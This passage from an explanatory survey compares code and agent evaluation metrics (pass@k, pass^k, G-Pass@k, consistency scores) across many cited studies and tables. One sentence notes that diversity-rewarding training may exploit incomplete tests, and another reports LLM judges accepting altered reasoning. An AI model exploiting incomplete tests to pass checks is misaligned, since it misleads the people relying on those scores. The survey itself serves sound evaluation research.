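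CoT-Pass@k relies on a judge to check the reasoning, and *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) found that judges miss errors. The study changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions and left the final answer alone. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. The average gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k was 19.7 percentage points for an older generation of models and 4.1 for a newer one. The smaller gap does not show that newer models guess less, because the judges rarely rejected bad reasoning that led to a correct answer.

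The guessing objection is much weaker for programs. Yue and colleagues consider it "nearly impossible" to pass all the tests by guesswork. The scoring guide for guessability in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives writing functioning code as an example of a task where guessing correctly is extremely unlikely or impossible. These are judgements, not measurements, but the arithmetic supports them when the tests are thorough.

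Suppose a function must answer yes or no, and a wrong program has an independent 50% chance of giving the right answer on each test. With eight tests, about as many as the average HumanEval problem has, a wrong program has a 1 in 256 chance of passing them all, and 100 such programs have a 32% chance of including at least one that passes. With 50 tests, the chance per program falls to about one in a quadrillion. In practice, wrong programs often give the right answer on most inputs, so lax tests accept them more often than in this example, which is the checker error discussed earlier.

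Results are mixed on whether base models overtake trained ones on code. Wen and colleagues cite another team's finding that a trained model kept its lead over its base model on LiveCodeBench as k grew. That team concluded that the base model was probably guessing, which would explain why it could catch up in mathematics but not in code. But Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones on code too, so guessing at short answers cannot explain every reversal.

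## Measured cases where the rankings diverge

The clearest measured reversals in ranking come from comparing two versions of one model that differ only in temperature, training or prompt. Most of the results below are for code, and those from mathematics are labeled.

### Temperature

The best temperature for a model can depend on k. Chen and colleagues tested a Codex model with 679 million parameters on HumanEval and got the highest pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the highest pass@100 at 0.8. They explain that a higher temperature helps when k is large because it makes the samples more varied, and pass@k measures only whether any of them is correct.

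An invented benchmark with two problems shows how this works. Each program depends on a choice between a right and a wrong algorithm. At T = 1, the model picks the right one 90% of the time on the first problem and 10% of the time on the second. Each program also has 20 places where a slip would break it, and at T = 1 the model avoids each slip 99% of the time. Applying the temperature formula to every choice gives:

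| | T = 0.2 | T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability, first problem | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Success probability, second problem | 0.00002 | 0.06 |
| Mean correctness | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Pass@100 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At temperature 0.2, the model makes almost no slips, but it nearly always uses the wrong algorithm on the second problem. At 0.8, slips break about 6% of its programs, but it uses the right algorithm on the second problem often enough that 100 samples almost always include a correct program.

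In *Beyond Pass@k: Redundancy-Aware RLVR for Multi-Sample Code Generation*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3-4B, after training it on MBPP, the set of simple Python tasks. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 raised its pass@100 and lowered its pass@1, much as temperature moved the Turbulence scores in different directions.

Testing two models at the same temperature may favour one of them. Chen and colleagues allowed for this when they compared Codex with the open model GPT-Neo by running GPT-Neo at three temperatures and reporting its best results.

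### Reinforcement learning on LiveCodeBench

Yue and colleagues found a reversal after reinforcement learning on code. They tested Code-R1, an open model that another team had trained on 12,000 programming problems, with a reward only for programs that passed the tests. Its starting point was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which had already learned to follow instructions, so this "base model" is not a raw one. The researchers ran both models on 880 LiveCodeBench problems at a temperature of 0.6:

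| | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.8% | about 50% |
| After reinforcement learning | 28.1% | 42.8% |

The trained model led by 4.3 percentage points with one attempt but trailed by about 7 points, or roughly 60 problems, with 128 attempts. The original model's curve was still rising steeply at k = 128 while the trained model's was levelling off, so the gap would probably have widened with more attempts. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ showed the same pattern.

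Yue and colleagues list which of about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems each model solved. Both models solved 19, the original model alone solved four others, and the trained model alone solved one. Either model might still be able to solve the problems it missed, since 128 failures in a row are compatible with a success probability of up to about 2.3%.

### The dispute over base models

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not teach it to solve new problems. They base this partly on perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had no higher perplexity than the more predictable of the base model's own answers. This is weak evidence, because the comparison used two mathematics problems with 16 answers from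 each model.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 mathematics problems, and tracked both metrics during training with GRPO:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
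| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell at every stage of training, even on the training problems. Most of the gain in pass@1 on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards.

The same experiments contain exceptions to the main result. The model trained with the Reinforce++ algorithm scored higher than the base model at both k = 1 and k = 256 on all three sets of mathematics problems. Its lead at k = 256 was at most 0.6 points, too small to show that training expanded what the model could do. But these results do show that a large gain in pass@1 can occur without a loss at k = 256.

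One reply is that the training runs were too short. Wen and colleagues report that the team behind ProRL, a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, suspected that earlier experiments covered only one subject and stopped before the model could really explore. The GRPO results above are evidence against this, since more steps made pass@256 worse, but they also cover only one subject and so do not test the full suggestion. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team saw new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

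Wen and colleagues base their reply on CoT-Pass@K, which requires valid reasoning as well as a correct answer. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, and saw the same reversal on ordinary pass@k as Yue and colleagues. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model clearly led on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, but its advantage was less apparent on two easier mathematics benchmarks, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

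This reply does little to explain the LiveCodeBench result, because lucky guesses are much rarer in code. AceReason-Nemotron, the trained model that kept its lead on that benchmark, is more relevant evidence.

More recent results on code also favour training. Le Bronnec and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with a simple reward for correct programs. They did this separately on three benchmarks: MBPP and two sets of competition problems, Code-Contest and TACO. They then drew 200 samples for each test problem and compared each trained model with its starting point, for a total of 2,745 comparisons:

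| | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change, in percentage points | +9.5 | +11.5 | +10.6 |
| Comparisons in which the score rose | 45.5% | 37.6% | 24.5% |
| Comparisons in which the score fell | 13.5% | 10.6% | 5.6% |

On average, the trained models' lead was about as large at k = 100 as at k = 1. Pass@100 fell in 5.6% of comparisons, so training did make the models less likely to solve some problems within 100 samples, but pass@100 rose more than four times as often.

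The test problems may explain why this result differs from Yue and colleagues'. Le Bronnec and colleagues trained and tested on separate problems from the same benchmark, so a model could gain by learning the benchmark's style. Code-R1, the model in Yue and colleagues' study, was trained on other collections and then tested on LiveCodeBench. The two studies show that reinforcement learning can lower pass@k at large k on code but does not always do so.

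### Rewriting the prompt as a story

Changing the prompt can also improve pass@k at large k but not at small k. In *StoryCoder*, Jang, Han and Yoo (2026) had a model rewrite each programming problem as a story before solving it. The model first chose a type of algorithm, such as dynamic programming, and a genre, such as fantasy adventure. It then wrote the task, constraints and examples into one narrative.

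The researchers made five stories per problem. They used each story once by itself and once with the original problem attached, for ten programs in all, and compared the results with ten programs from the original prompt. Some of the pass@10 scores were:

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | Average of eight open models, original prompt | Average of eight open models, stories |
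|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (105 problems) | 96.2% | 96.2% | 81.3% | 89.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (175 problems) | 53.1% | 57.1% | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| CodeForces (265 problems) | 60.0% | 67.6% | 19.0% | 28.6% |

Jang and colleagues report that stories beat repeated sampling except at small k (about 1 to 4). A user who wanted a single program would therefore have no clear reason to use stories. On the two harder benchmarks, the advantage of stories kept growing as k increased.

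Part of the explanation is that the ten attempts use different prompts. Suppose five prompts for a problem each give a success probability of 0.6 and the other five give 0. The mean is 0.3, and the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.4⁵, or 1.0%. If every prompt gave 0.3, the mean would be the same, but the chance of ten failures would be 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. For a given mean, pass@k is lower when the success probability varies between problems, but higher when it varies between the prompts for one problem.

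The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the stories. The researchers generated the code at a temperature of 0.2, which Chen and colleagues had found best for a single attempt, not for many. With the original prompt, the samples appear to have been nearly identical, since five of the eight open models had the same HumanEval score at k = 10 as at k = 5. The stories added the variety that the low temperature had removed. A fairer baseline would have used the original prompt at a higher temperature.

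The open models also had help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote their stories. The gains were smaller for three more recent models on LiveCodeBench, with five attempts per problem. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 51.4% to 53.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 65.1% to 66.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 61.1% to 61.7%. With 175 problems, these gains amount to one to four problems.

### Training a model to do well on pass@k

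If a system will make k attempts and check them, a developer can train the model for pass@k instead of for mean correctness. Each problem then counts in proportion to the slope of its pass@k curve, k(1 − p)^(k−1), so hard problems matter more. For k = 8, the weights are:

| Success probability | Weight in training for the mean | Weight in training for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.7 |
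| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.0000008 |

On any single problem, raising p raises both metrics, so the new weights alone do not explain why pass@1 would fall. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflict to all problems sharing the same model parameters, which means that a change that helps with one problem can hurt another.

If a training step raises a hard problem's success probability from 0.05 to 0.06 and lowers an easy one's from 0.90 to 0.88, the mean falls from 0.475 to 0.470. Average pass@8 still rises from 0.668 to 0.695, because the easy problem's pass@8 remains almost exactly 1. Training for pass@8 would therefore favor a step that training for the mean would avoid.

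Barakat and colleagues give an exact condition for this. For each problem, they take the parameter change that would raise its success probability fastest and compute an agreement score, which is positive if that change would also raise the mean and negative if it would lower it. A small step of pass@k training lowers the mean when the average score, weighted as above, is negative. With equal weights, the average score cannot be negative.

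Mean per-sample correctness and pass@k can conflict only if some problems have negative scores and those problems carry enough weight. A larger k makes a conflict more likely if those problems are also hard. If the hard problems have positive scores, training for pass@k can raise both metrics.

The researchers found such a conflict in mathematics. They took 86 problems that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved less than 10% of the time and 464 that it solved more than 85% of the time. The hard problems tended to have negative scores and the easy ones positive scores. The average score was positive with equal weights but negative with the pass@k weights, even though easy problems outnumbered hard ones by more than five to one.

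They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five separate runs and tested it on 500 other mathematics problems, with 32 samples each:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Agreement between the two training directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

The last column runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the direction that raises pass@8 fastest would lower pass@1. It turned negative by step 125, as pass@1 began to fall. Pass@8 finished 1.65 points higher and pass@1 finished 2.40 points lower, each with a 95% margin of about half a point. Barakat and colleagues note that *Pass@K Policy Optimization* reports a similar trade-off in training for code.

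### The same trade-off on code

Le Bronnec and colleagues compared training for correctness with two ways of training for pass@k. Training for correctness gives every correct program credit. The simpler pass@k method, Pass@k-RLVR, gives a program credit only if it is the only correct one in its group of k, so the model learns little from problems it already solves often. The other method, PKPO, applies this rule to every subset of k programs in a larger group and averages the results.

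The researchers trained Qwen3-4B five times with each method on TACO. The averages and standard deviations, in percentages, were:

| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 25.2 ± 1.4 | 40.8 ± 1.2 | 51.2 ± 2.0 |
| Pass@k-RLVR | 15.7 ± 2.8 | 35.1 ± 4.4 | 49.7 ± 4.6 |
| PKPO | 20.6 ± 1.4 | 42.3 ± 1.1 | 56.4 ± 1.7 |

Training for correctness scored 4.6 points higher than PKPO at k = 1 and 5.2 points lower at k = 100. Both gaps are large compared with the variation between runs, which makes this one of the best-supported ranking reversals on code.

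The ranking of PKPO and training for correctness also reversed between k = 1 and k = 100 in six of the nine model-benchmark combinations, although the researchers ran most of these only once. In one of the six, the two methods differed by only 0.1 points at k = 1.

Training for pass@k does not guarantee a higher pass@k than training for correctness. In the main experiment, with one run per method, Pass@k-RLVR led training for correctness on TACO by 55.4% to 48.9% at k = 100. Averaged over five runs, it was slightly behind, so the apparent reversal in the rankings did not hold up when the training was repeated. For Olmo3-7B on both sets of competition problems, it was behind at every k reported.

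### Rewarding different programs

Le Bronnec and colleagues also measured how similar a model's programs for the same problem were, using JPlag, a code plagiarism detector that largely ignores changes to variable names and formatting. Compared with the starting model, training for correctness made the programs more alike in 57.2% of comparisons, while Pass@k-RLVR made them more varied in 66.9%.

Variety has no direct effect on pass@k. A model that writes the same correct program for a problem 30% of the time has the same pass@k on that problem as one that writes 30 different correct programs 1% of the time each. But variety during training can keep the model from converging on one approach. This matters when the model's most common approach to a problem is wrong, because it can then solve the problem only by sometimes trying another.

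The study tested this by adding a reward for programs that differed from the rest of their group, while keeping the reward for correctness. The combined reward had the highest score at k = 1, 10 and 100 in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Rewarding variety alone made the programs more varied, but correctness collapsed.

The evidence for a gain is stronger at large k than at k = 1. In five runs on TACO, the new method averaged 59.0% at k = 100, compared with 51.2% for training on correctness alone. At k = 1, the averages were 26.5% and 25.2%, respectively, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

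On MBPP, pass@1 averaged 89.8% with the new method, which rewards variety, and 72.3% without it. The gain is surprisingly large, and the researchers acknowledge that methods like theirs may exploit incomplete tests. Running the programs on more tests would show how much of the gain comes from programs that are actually correct.

### Where the metrics agree

When one model is much stronger than another, it usually leads on both metrics. Chen and colleagues' HumanEval results for five early systems have the same order in both columns:

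| System | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabnine | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-Neo | 6.4% | 21.3% |
| GPT-J | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 28.8% | 70.2% |
| Codex-S | 37.7% | 77.5% |

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can also raise both metrics. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above the original on math problems at every k they tested.

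The choice of metric also matters little when models score near 100%. If the model with the higher mean scores 97%, its pass@k is at least 97%, so another model's pass@k can be at most 3 points higher, or about five of HumanEval's 164 problems. For the invented Models A and B, with means of 20% and 36%, the limit is 64 points.

Jang and colleagues' results with the original prompts show how little extra attempts add on an easy benchmark:

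| | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 96.2% |
| HumanEval, GPT-4.1 mini | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| CodeForces, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2% | 60.0% |
| CodeForces, GPT-4.1 mini | 34.6% | 38.9% |

On HumanEval, doubling the number of attempts let Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini each solve at most about one more problem, and they ended with the same score. On CodeForces, it raised scores by about 8 points for Gemini and 4 for GPT-4.1 mini.

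Two models can swap places near the top of a scale, but the differences there are too small to mean much. When stories replaced the original prompts, GPT-4.1 mini's pass@10 on HumanEval fell from 96.2% to 94.3%, a difference of two problems.

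## Success on every attempt as a measure of reliability

A model with a mean correctness of 50% may solve half of the problems every time and never solve the rest, or it may solve every problem half of the time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to average success rates because an average cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

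The difference matters most when the same task comes up repeatedly. Suppose a company has a model write a sales report program from the same instructions every night. If the model is steady, meaning it always or never solves a given problem, the company can check the first night's program and know whether the later ones will be correct. If the model is erratic and solves each problem half of the time, Tuesday's program has a 50% chance of being wrong even if Monday's was correct.

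Mean correctness is enough to measure reliability over a stream of different tasks. If ten problems are picked at random from a large set, a model with a mean correctness of 0.5 has a 0.5¹⁰ chance, or about 1 in 1,000, of solving all ten, whether it is steady or erratic. The mean therefore measures how often a system fails over varied work, but not whether it can repeat a success.

### Pass^k and its origin in τ-bench

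Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that k attempts at the same problem all succeed, averaged over problems. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer service agents. The agent talks to a customer simulated by GPT-4 and uses software tools to change orders or flight bookings. An attempt succeeds if the final database matches the only correct outcome and the agent has told the customer everything required. Yao and colleagues considered pass@k suitable for code, where unit tests can identify a successful attempt, but wanted a measure of consistency for work such as customer service.

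The estimator counts groups of samples, as the one for pass@k does. With n samples, c of them correct, C(c, k) of the C(n, k) possible groups contain only successes, so

pass^k estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

At k = 1 the estimate is c/n, so pass^1, pass@1 and mean correctness are the same number. For the invented problem B, with two correct samples out of five, one of the ten possible pairs contains only correct samples, so the estimate is 0.1 for k = 2. It is 0 for any larger k.

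Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives 0.16 for the same pair. This shortcut is biased upwards, while the matching shortcut for pass@k is biased downwards. For k = 2, the average error has size p(1 − p)/n in both cases.

An explainer for developers, *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), gives the example of a flight-rebooking agent that succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts. It estimates the chance that three attempts all succeed by cubing the success rate, which gives 34.3%. Of all possible groups of three drawn from those 100 attempts, 33.9% contain only successes. With 7 successes in 10 attempts, cubing the rate would still give 34.3%, but counting the groups would give 29.2%.

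pass^3 is the chance that three attempts at the same request all succeed. If some requests are harder than others, its average over requests is higher than the cube of the mean success rate. The explainer gives that cube as the chance of handling three rebooking requests in a row, which is correct if the three are different requests picked at random.

GPT-4o, the best agent in the original τ-bench tests, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had completed every task with probability 0.612, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have completed many tasks almost every time. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so the customer's wording changed from run to run. In τ-bench, pass^k therefore also measures how well an agent handles different phrasings of the same request.

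### Why equal means can give opposite rankings

The steady and erratic models have the same mean, and the other two metrics rank them in opposite orders:

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correctness | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pass@2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pass^2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Pass@5 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Pass^5 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass^k on that problem is p^k, which rises more steeply as p increases. Raising p from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.41 to the problem's pass^5, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.00001. For a given mean m, pass^k therefore ranges from m^k, when every problem has the same success probability, to m, when the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the lower limit for agents whose runs share hidden conditions, such as the difficulty of the task.

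For a problem with per-sample correctness p, pass@2 is 2p − p² and pass^2 is p², so they add up to 2p. Averaged over a benchmark, they add up to twice the mean per-sample correctness. If two models have the same mean, the one that leads on pass@2 therefore trails on pass^2 by the same amount. A model with a much higher mean can still lead on both.

Some researchers divide pass^k by the mean to separate consistency from ability. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, does this with k = 3. The resulting ratio still depends partly on ability. For a model that solves every problem with the same probability p, the ratio is p², which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.81 at p = 0.9.

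### G-Pass@k, for anything between one success and all

Requiring k successes out of k is strict, and requiring one is lenient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed G-Pass@k to cover the range between them. It has a threshold τ, and it is the probability that at least a share τ of the k attempts succeed. If ⌈τk⌉ is τk rounded up to a whole number, the estimate for one problem is

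G-Pass@k = Σ C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), summed over j from ⌈τk⌉ to c.

Each term is the share of groups with exactly j successes. As τ approaches 0, G-Pass@k becomes pass@k, and at τ = 1 it is pass^k. Cover@τ sets its threshold on the success probability, whereas G-Pass@k sets its threshold on the number of successes in k attempts. Evaluators can estimate G-Pass@k without bias.

For problem B with k = 3, the chance of at least one success is 0.9, the chance of at least two is 0.3, and the chance of three is 0. These average 0.4, the problem's mean correctness. The average equals mean correctness for any k, because the chances from at least one success up to k successes add up to the expected number of successes, which is k times the mean correctness. Liu and colleagues' summary score, mG-Pass@k, averages only the stricter half of these chances. For k = 16, it covers the chances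 of at least 9 to at least 16 successes.

Their results are from mathematics and older models. On LiveMathBench, a set of competition and exam problems, they drew 48 samples per problem and used k = 16:

| Model | At least 8 of 16 correct | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6% | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 74.9% | 65.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 47.3% | 39.6% | 29.0% |
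| Mistral-Large-Instruct | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |

Mistral-Large trails Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9 points when half of the answers must be correct but leads by 3.9 points when all of them must be.

### Five runs of 100 LeetCode problems

Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared mean correctness with success on every run for generated code in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*. They took the 100 newest free problems on the programming practice site LeetCode and had 16 models attempt each one five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, producing 16,000 Python programs. They used a temperature of 0.3 for every model whose temperature could be set.

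Their "perfect stability rate" is the share of problems solved in all five runs. This is pass^5 estimated from five samples, like Turbulence's score for five successes out of five. Some of the results were:

| Model | Prompt | Mean correctness | All five correct | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Detailed | 53.8% | 36% | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Detailed | 52.8% | 43% | 9.8 |
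| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Minimal | 48.2% | 33% | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Minimal | 51.4% | 47% | 4.4 |
| o4-mini | Detailed | 86.2% | 75% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Detailed | 84.2% | 74% | 10.2 |
| o4-mini | Minimal | 85.6% | 69% | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Minimal | 84.4% | 75% | 9.4 |
| Qwen-Turbo | Detailed | 34.4% | 32% | 2.4 |

The mean can never be lower than the all-five score, and in the study it was up to 17.8 points higher.

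Zhou and colleagues conclude that the gap is largest for models in the middle of the range. The table only loosely supports this, since o4-mini had a gap of 16.6 points with a mean of 85.6%. A problem that the model solves with probability p adds p − p⁵ to the gap, which is largest when p is about 0.67 and zero when the model always or never solves the problem. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest therefore has a mean of 50% and a gap of zero.

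### Whether the ranking really reversed

With the detailed prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher mean score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but a lower score for success on all five runs. Both differences are small, at five programs out of 500 for the mean and seven problems out of 100 for success on all five runs. The 95% intervals for the second score, about 27–46% for Gemini and 34–53% for Claude, overlap widely. Both models attempted the same problems, so a paired test could detect a smaller difference, but the study used such tests only to compare prompts.

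The reversal also disappeared with the minimal prompt, where Claude led on both scores. Another pair, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, swapped places with the minimal prompt but not with the detailed one.

There is better evidence that Gemini was less consistent than Claude, because its gap was much larger with both prompts. The study's variance figures for the detailed prompt imply that Gemini had mixed results on 30 to 44 problems and Claude on 16 to 20. Adding the problems solved every time gives Gemini a pass@5 of 66–80% and Claude one of 59–63%. (This assumes that the variances leave out a small-sample correction in the paper's formula. With the correction, the printed values could not arise from 100 problems and five runs.)

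Zhou and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a different pair of models. GPT-4.1 has higher mean correctness than GPT-4.1-mini, 59.6% to 58.4%, but solves a smaller share of problems in all five runs, 47.5% to 50.0%. The 47.5% must be an error or come from a different number of problems, because a share of 100 problems has to be a whole percentage. With the minimal prompt, the two models tie on the mean, and GPT-4.1 solves the larger share in all five runs, 49% to 47%.

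Across all 32 combinations of model and prompt, the mean and the all-five score have a correlation of 0.985. The means range so widely, from 30% to 86%, that both scores will mostly reflect which models are strong and which are weak. The mean is therefore a good guide to the all-five score when models are far apart. Models with similar means could still rank in the opposite order on the all-five score, but this study is too small to establish any such reversals.

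### Repeated runs of coding agents

Agents that work on whole repositories show similar gaps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The last column shows what the scores for two of them would be if every problem had the same success probability:

| Model | Metric | Measured | If all problems were equally hard |
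|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | Mean correctness | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| | Pass@5 | 52.9% | 87.9% |
| | Pass^5 | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | Mean correctness | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| | Pass@5 | 76.2% | 99.4% |
| | Pass^5 | 49.1% | 10.3% |

Both agents fall between the steady and erratic extremes. Devstral-2 solved about half of the problems in all five attempts, about a quarter in none, and the rest in only some.

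*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents three times on each of 284 tasks, which involved writing tests, restructuring code and answering questions about a codebase. Even the best agents lost 30–50% of their mean score when all three runs had to succeed (pass^3). With the same simple agent software, Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher mean than GPT-5.4 (38.9% versus 38.0%) but a lower pass^3 (27.1% versus 28.9%). This reversal is also too small to rely on, since each mean has a margin of error of about 3.3 points.

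The same results include a larger difference that is easier to trust. When each model ran in its maker's own software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a mean of 31.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a mean of 25.2%, but their pass^3 scores were almost equal, at 14.4% and 13.9%. Most of Sonnet's lead in the mean came from tasks that it completed only some of the time.

### Princeton's consistency score

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two non-programming benchmarks, using 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing, files and some code.

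The outcome consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate estimated from repeated runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half of the time. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829 for GPT-5.5. An agent would get about the same consistency score if it succeeded half of the time on 17% of the tasks and always succeeded or always failed on each of the rest.

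Expanding the square and averaging over tasks gives an outcome consistency of 1 − 4 × (mean correctness − pass^2). Outcome consistency and pass^2 therefore rank agents with the same mean correctness in the same order. The score still depends partly on accuracy, since an agent with a mean correctness of 95% must score at least 0.81.

Princeton University's *Key Findings* reports that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Overall reliability includes outcome consistency, as well as how well agents cope with changed conditions and predict their own failures. Outcome consistency alone remained low for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Another possible reason is that a weak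 model counts as fully consistent on tasks it fails every time.

Agents can become more dependable in the everyday sense even if their consistency score stays flat. By the formula above, if the mean rises by 10 points and outcome consistency stays the same, pass^2 also rises by 10 points.

### Eight runs of accounting tasks

Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) plotted pass@k and pass^k for every k from 1 to 8 in *APEX-Accounting*, published in July. The benchmark has 160 bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling accounts, so it too is evidence about agents and not about code. A task has 13.7 grading criteria on average, and a run passes only if it meets all of them. Four of the nine models scored:

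| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.1% | 13.8% | 0.0% |

Benchek and colleagues note that pass@8 and pass^8 rank the models differently, but the leads are small. GPT-5.6 Sol leads on pass^8 by about one task, and Muse Spark leads on pass@8 by about two. The 95% intervals for pass^8 overlap, running from 0.6% to 5.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0% to 4.4% for the two models behind it.

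The results show that every model is far from repeating its successes consistently on these tasks. They also show that pass^k can fail to distinguish between models on hard benchmarks. Five of the nine models scored exactly 0 on pass^8, although their pass@1 ranged from 0.2% to 4.1%. On easy benchmarks, pass@k can fail to distinguish between models for the opposite reason, because many score close to 100%.

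### Correct answers that the checker rejects

When k is large, wrongly accepted programs inflate pass@k, while wrongly rejected ones have little effect on it. The reverse is true of pass^k, because one wrong rejection makes the whole group of k attempts count as a failure. If a model always solves a problem and the checker rejects 1% of correct programs at random, the measured pass^10 is about 90% and pass^100 is about 37%.

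APEX-Accounting uses a language model to grade each criterion, and in a test against human experts the model recognised 97.4% of the criteria that an answer had met. If its errors were independent, a perfect answer to a task with 14 criteria would pass about 70% of the time, and eight perfect answers in a row would all pass about 5% of the time. Real errors probably cluster on a few ambiguous criteria, so fewer perfect answers would fail, but some of the drop from pass@1 to pass^8 may still come from grading errors.

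### The choice of k

Pass^k falls as k grows, while pass@k rises, and the choice of k can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose one model solves every problem with probability 0.95, and another always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. The first model leads on pass^k up to k = 6, where it scores 74%. At k = 7 it drops to just under 70% and falls behind, although its mean per-sample correctness is 25 points higher.

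As k increases further, pass^k approaches the share of problems that a model solves with probability 1. In theory that share is 0 for any model that samples from its full vocabulary, since every wrong program has some chance of appearing. Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass@k and pass^k as optimistic and pessimistic bounds on performance, but both bounds change with k.

The choice of k should depend on how people will use the system. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish assistants, whose work a person reviews, from agents that act unattended. A developer who reads each suggestion can tolerate occasional failures, so a low pass^k may be acceptable. For the sales report that a model rewrites every night without review, a year of use means k = 365. To have a 90% chance of a year without a failure, the model needs a success probability of about 99.97% per night. Five successes in five test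 runs are far too few to establish that, because they are compatible with any success probability above about 55% at the 95% confidence level.

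## How many samples a stable ranking needs

A benchmark score has two sources of random error. The model might have produced different samples for the same problems, and the benchmark might have contained different problems of the same kind. Drawing more samples per problem reduces only the first.

### Error from the samples and error from the problems

Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems with probability 0.5. With one sample per problem, its mean correctness has a standard error, or typical distance from the true value, of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), which is 5 percentage points. With five samples per problem, it is 2.2 points, and halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

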